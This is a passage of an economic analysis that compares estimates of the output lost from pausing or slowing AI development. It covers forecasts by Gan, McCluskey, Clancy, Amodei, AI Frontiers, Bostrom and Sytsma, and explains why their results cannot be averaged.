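The five-year losses look small because services grow so quickly. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two years, so losing all of the first two years removes only about 7 percent of the five-year total. Losses in the next six months make up the rest of the 13 percent.

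In Gan's model, AI also stops improving once it outperforms top experts. The delayed laboratory reaches that level a year late, and from then on it offers the same quality it would have offered without the delay. If AI kept improving, customers would stay a year behind and the loss would continue.

Gan also assumes that the laboratory's computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the rules are, but a company with no customers for 30 months under the strict policy would have trouble paying for the chips. The growth rates and productivity figures are illustrative, not estimates. Gan's percentages apply to the services of a frontier laboratory, and converting them into a share of GDP would require knowing how much those services add to output.

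### A two-year pause from 2028

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey published a forecast on the Bayesian Investor blog of how a two-year pause would affect markets, partly out of concern for his own investments. He assumes that:

- An international agency sharply limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028.
- The limits apply to data centres above a threshold, set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026.
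- AI's abilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed during the pause, and spending on training falls by 90 percent at first.
- After the pause, AI improves at half the speed it would have without regulation.
- Robotics adds about as much to the economy as it would have without a pause.
- Without a pause, GDP growth rises gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040.

McCluskey presents the 30 percent as what markets would predict in 2028, not as his own estimate. He gives no growth rate for the economy under the pause, so the forecast provides little direct evidence of lost GDP. He expects interest rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with the pause and 11 percent without it. Under the simple formula linking interest rates to expected growth, that four-point difference would mean growth about four points lower with the pause. But he also expects heavy borrowing for AI investment to push rates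 up, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

His model also projects revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry. The last column below is a new calculation of what would happen if revenue stood still for two years and then grew exactly as it would have done from 2028.

| Year | No pause | McCluskey's pause | Two-year delay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
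| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 2035 | $32 trillion | $7 trillion | $14 trillion |
| 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion | $101 trillion |

In McCluskey's scenario, a two-year pause leaves the AI industry about five and a half years behind by 2040. Lost revenue totals about $540 trillion by then, with less than 1 percent of it lost during the pause. The two-year delay alone accounts for about $340 trillion of the total, and the slower progress that McCluskey assumes after the pause accounts for the other $200 trillion.

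His share-price estimates show the same pattern. He expects a two-year pause to make the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fall by 27.8 percent immediately and be 17.6 percent down after a year. The immediate fall would be 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one, so the length of the pause makes little difference. If AI then progressed at 75 percent of its unregulated speed instead of 50 percent, the immediate fall would be 24.5 percent. Much of the estimated damage therefore comes from investors giving up on very fast growth, and little from the two-year wait.

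Neither revenue nor share prices measure output. If a company replaces $100,000 of salaries with $60,000 of AI services, the AI industry's revenue rises by $60,000 even if the company produces no more. Share prices can fall because investors become nervous, and McCluskey expects investors to overreact at first. His model's summary also lists an implied $840 trillion loss in the value of AI companies, almost twelve times its $72 trillion figure for the entire S&P 500.

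### A trillion dollars for a tenth of a point

Shorter claims about the value of growth circulate more widely than these models. *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, published by the economist Matt Clancy in April 2026, estimates what the United States would gain if income per person grew by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year.

With GDP at about $90,000 per person, the extra growth is worth $90 each. Clancy assumes that growth then returns to 2 percent but that the $90 remains, since later technology builds on earlier technology. The average American is about 40 and might retire at 65, which gives 25 years of benefits:

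$90 × 25 years × 340 million people = $765 billion

Another $479 billion comes from better health. Clancy assumes that faster progress would lengthen each life by 1.8 days and values a year of life at $282,000. The lost output alone is $765 billion, or 2.5 percent of a year's GDP, and adding health brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

The arithmetic is correct but leaves out discounting, population change and the growth of the $90 over time. Clancy's fuller model includes these and also gives $1.2 trillion.

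Clancy's essay is about technological progress in general and does not discuss an AI pause. Its result would apply to a pause only if the economy never made up the lost growth. A one-year delay to Acemoglu's gains would lower output by a similar percentage each year, but the economy would catch up after ten years. The delay would therefore cost about $300 billion, compared with Clancy's $765 billion.

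### Nine percent growth instead of ten

In the August 2025 interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Collison, 2025), John Collison asked Amodei whether the greater risk was that regulation would slow AI's benefits. Amodei replied that the real choice might be to accept 9 percent economic growth instead of 10 and "buy insurance against all of these risks". He did not say how long growth would be lower or how he had arrived at the one-point difference, so his figures illustrate a trade-off rather than estimate its size.

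Growing at 9 percent a year instead of 10 would still have a substantial cost. After ten years, the economy would be 2.37 times its original size instead of 2.59 times, leaving it about 9 percent smaller and almost a year behind. Over the decade, it would lose about one year of today's output, or roughly $30 trillion for the United States.

Amodei said in the same interview that he did not favour a pause. A year later he was asking for an extra year or two. If growth would otherwise jump from 2 to 10 percent, delaying all of AI's growth by one year would bring the decade's average to 9.2 percent, and a two-year delay would bring it to 8.4 percent. On these assumptions, his newer proposal would give up about as much growth as the trade he described in 2025, or somewhat more.

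After that, a one-year delay leaves the economy about 7 percent smaller for as long as the fast growth continues. If growth stays at 9 percent instead of 10, the economy falls further behind each year and is about 17 percent smaller after twenty years.

### The quadrillion-dollar gap

AI Frontiers reports a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars in total over ten years. The article puts this figure next to a chart of projected American GDP, so a reader could easily take it for the difference in 2035 alone. If US output starts at $31 trillion and grows by either 2 or 30 percent a year, the difference in 2035 is between $300 and $400 trillion, depending on whether the faster growth begins in 2026 or 2027.

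The chart also applies growth rates from very different studies to the United States, including Epoch AI's forecast for the whole world. In that forecast, growth reaches 30 percent only by 2035. If American growth rose steadily from 2 percent in 2025 to 30 percent in 2035, the ten-year total would be about $0.35 quadrillion.

At the current $126 trillion a year, a quadrillion dollars is about eight years of world output. AI Frontiers says it is more than a decade's worth, which is a little too high.

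### Bostrom's estimate in years of life

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known recent analysis of when to build superintelligence. It measures the loss from waiting in quality-adjusted years of life, so it does not help much in estimating lost income. Prosperity enters its models only as part of the quality of life. In one version, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today, but Bostrom chose that number as an example and did not derive it from a forecast of output.

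Bostrom's preferred dates also do not imply a figure for income, because a much richer future would have almost the same recommended delay as a moderately rich one. In these models, once life after superintelligence is good enough, making it 1,000 or 10,000 times better than today's barely changes the best date.

### Why the estimates can't be averaged

| Source | What changes | For how long | Compared with | Result |
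|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | AI never works without people | Until 2045 | Safe agents throughout the economy | Output 3.6 times larger on average with agents |
| Sytsma | Agents start to multiply earlier | One year | The original takeoff date | 0.6 years of output, including ordinary growth |
| Gan | A laboratory puts safety research first | 7.5 or 12 months, then a slower share for development | Development at full speed | 4.1% or 13% of five-year service value |
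| Bayesian Investor | Limits on large data centres, then slower progress | Two years, then until at least 2040 | Growth rising to 30% a year | Share prices 27.8% lower at first |
| Clancy | Growth is 0.1 points higher | One year | Ordinary growth of 2% | $765 billion of income |

An average of these results would not describe any policy. Sytsma's 0.6 years of output and Clancy's 0.025 years average about 0.3, but Sytsma assumes a workforce of AI agents and Clancy assumes an economy growing at its usual rate. An average would also combine losses from a permanent ban on autonomous AI, a year's delay and a slightly lower growth rate. More studies of the same kinds would not solve this, because the results differ because of the studies' designs, not random error.

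It makes more sense to start with the study closest to a particular policy and adjust it. For a pause on new models, the closest is Sytsma's estimate for an earlier takeoff, which falls to about 0.4 years of output per year of delay once ordinary growth is excluded. If a 12-month pause delayed agents by only five months, as in Gan's model of a laboratory that keeps buying chips, the loss would be about 0.17 years of output, or $5 trillion for the United States. That figure depends on Sytsma's guesses, including how many agents a chip can run and how much the economy invests in computing. When all the uncertain inputs vary together, the loss per year of delay, including ordinary growth, ranges from 0.2 to 3.8 years of output in the middle 90 percent of runs.
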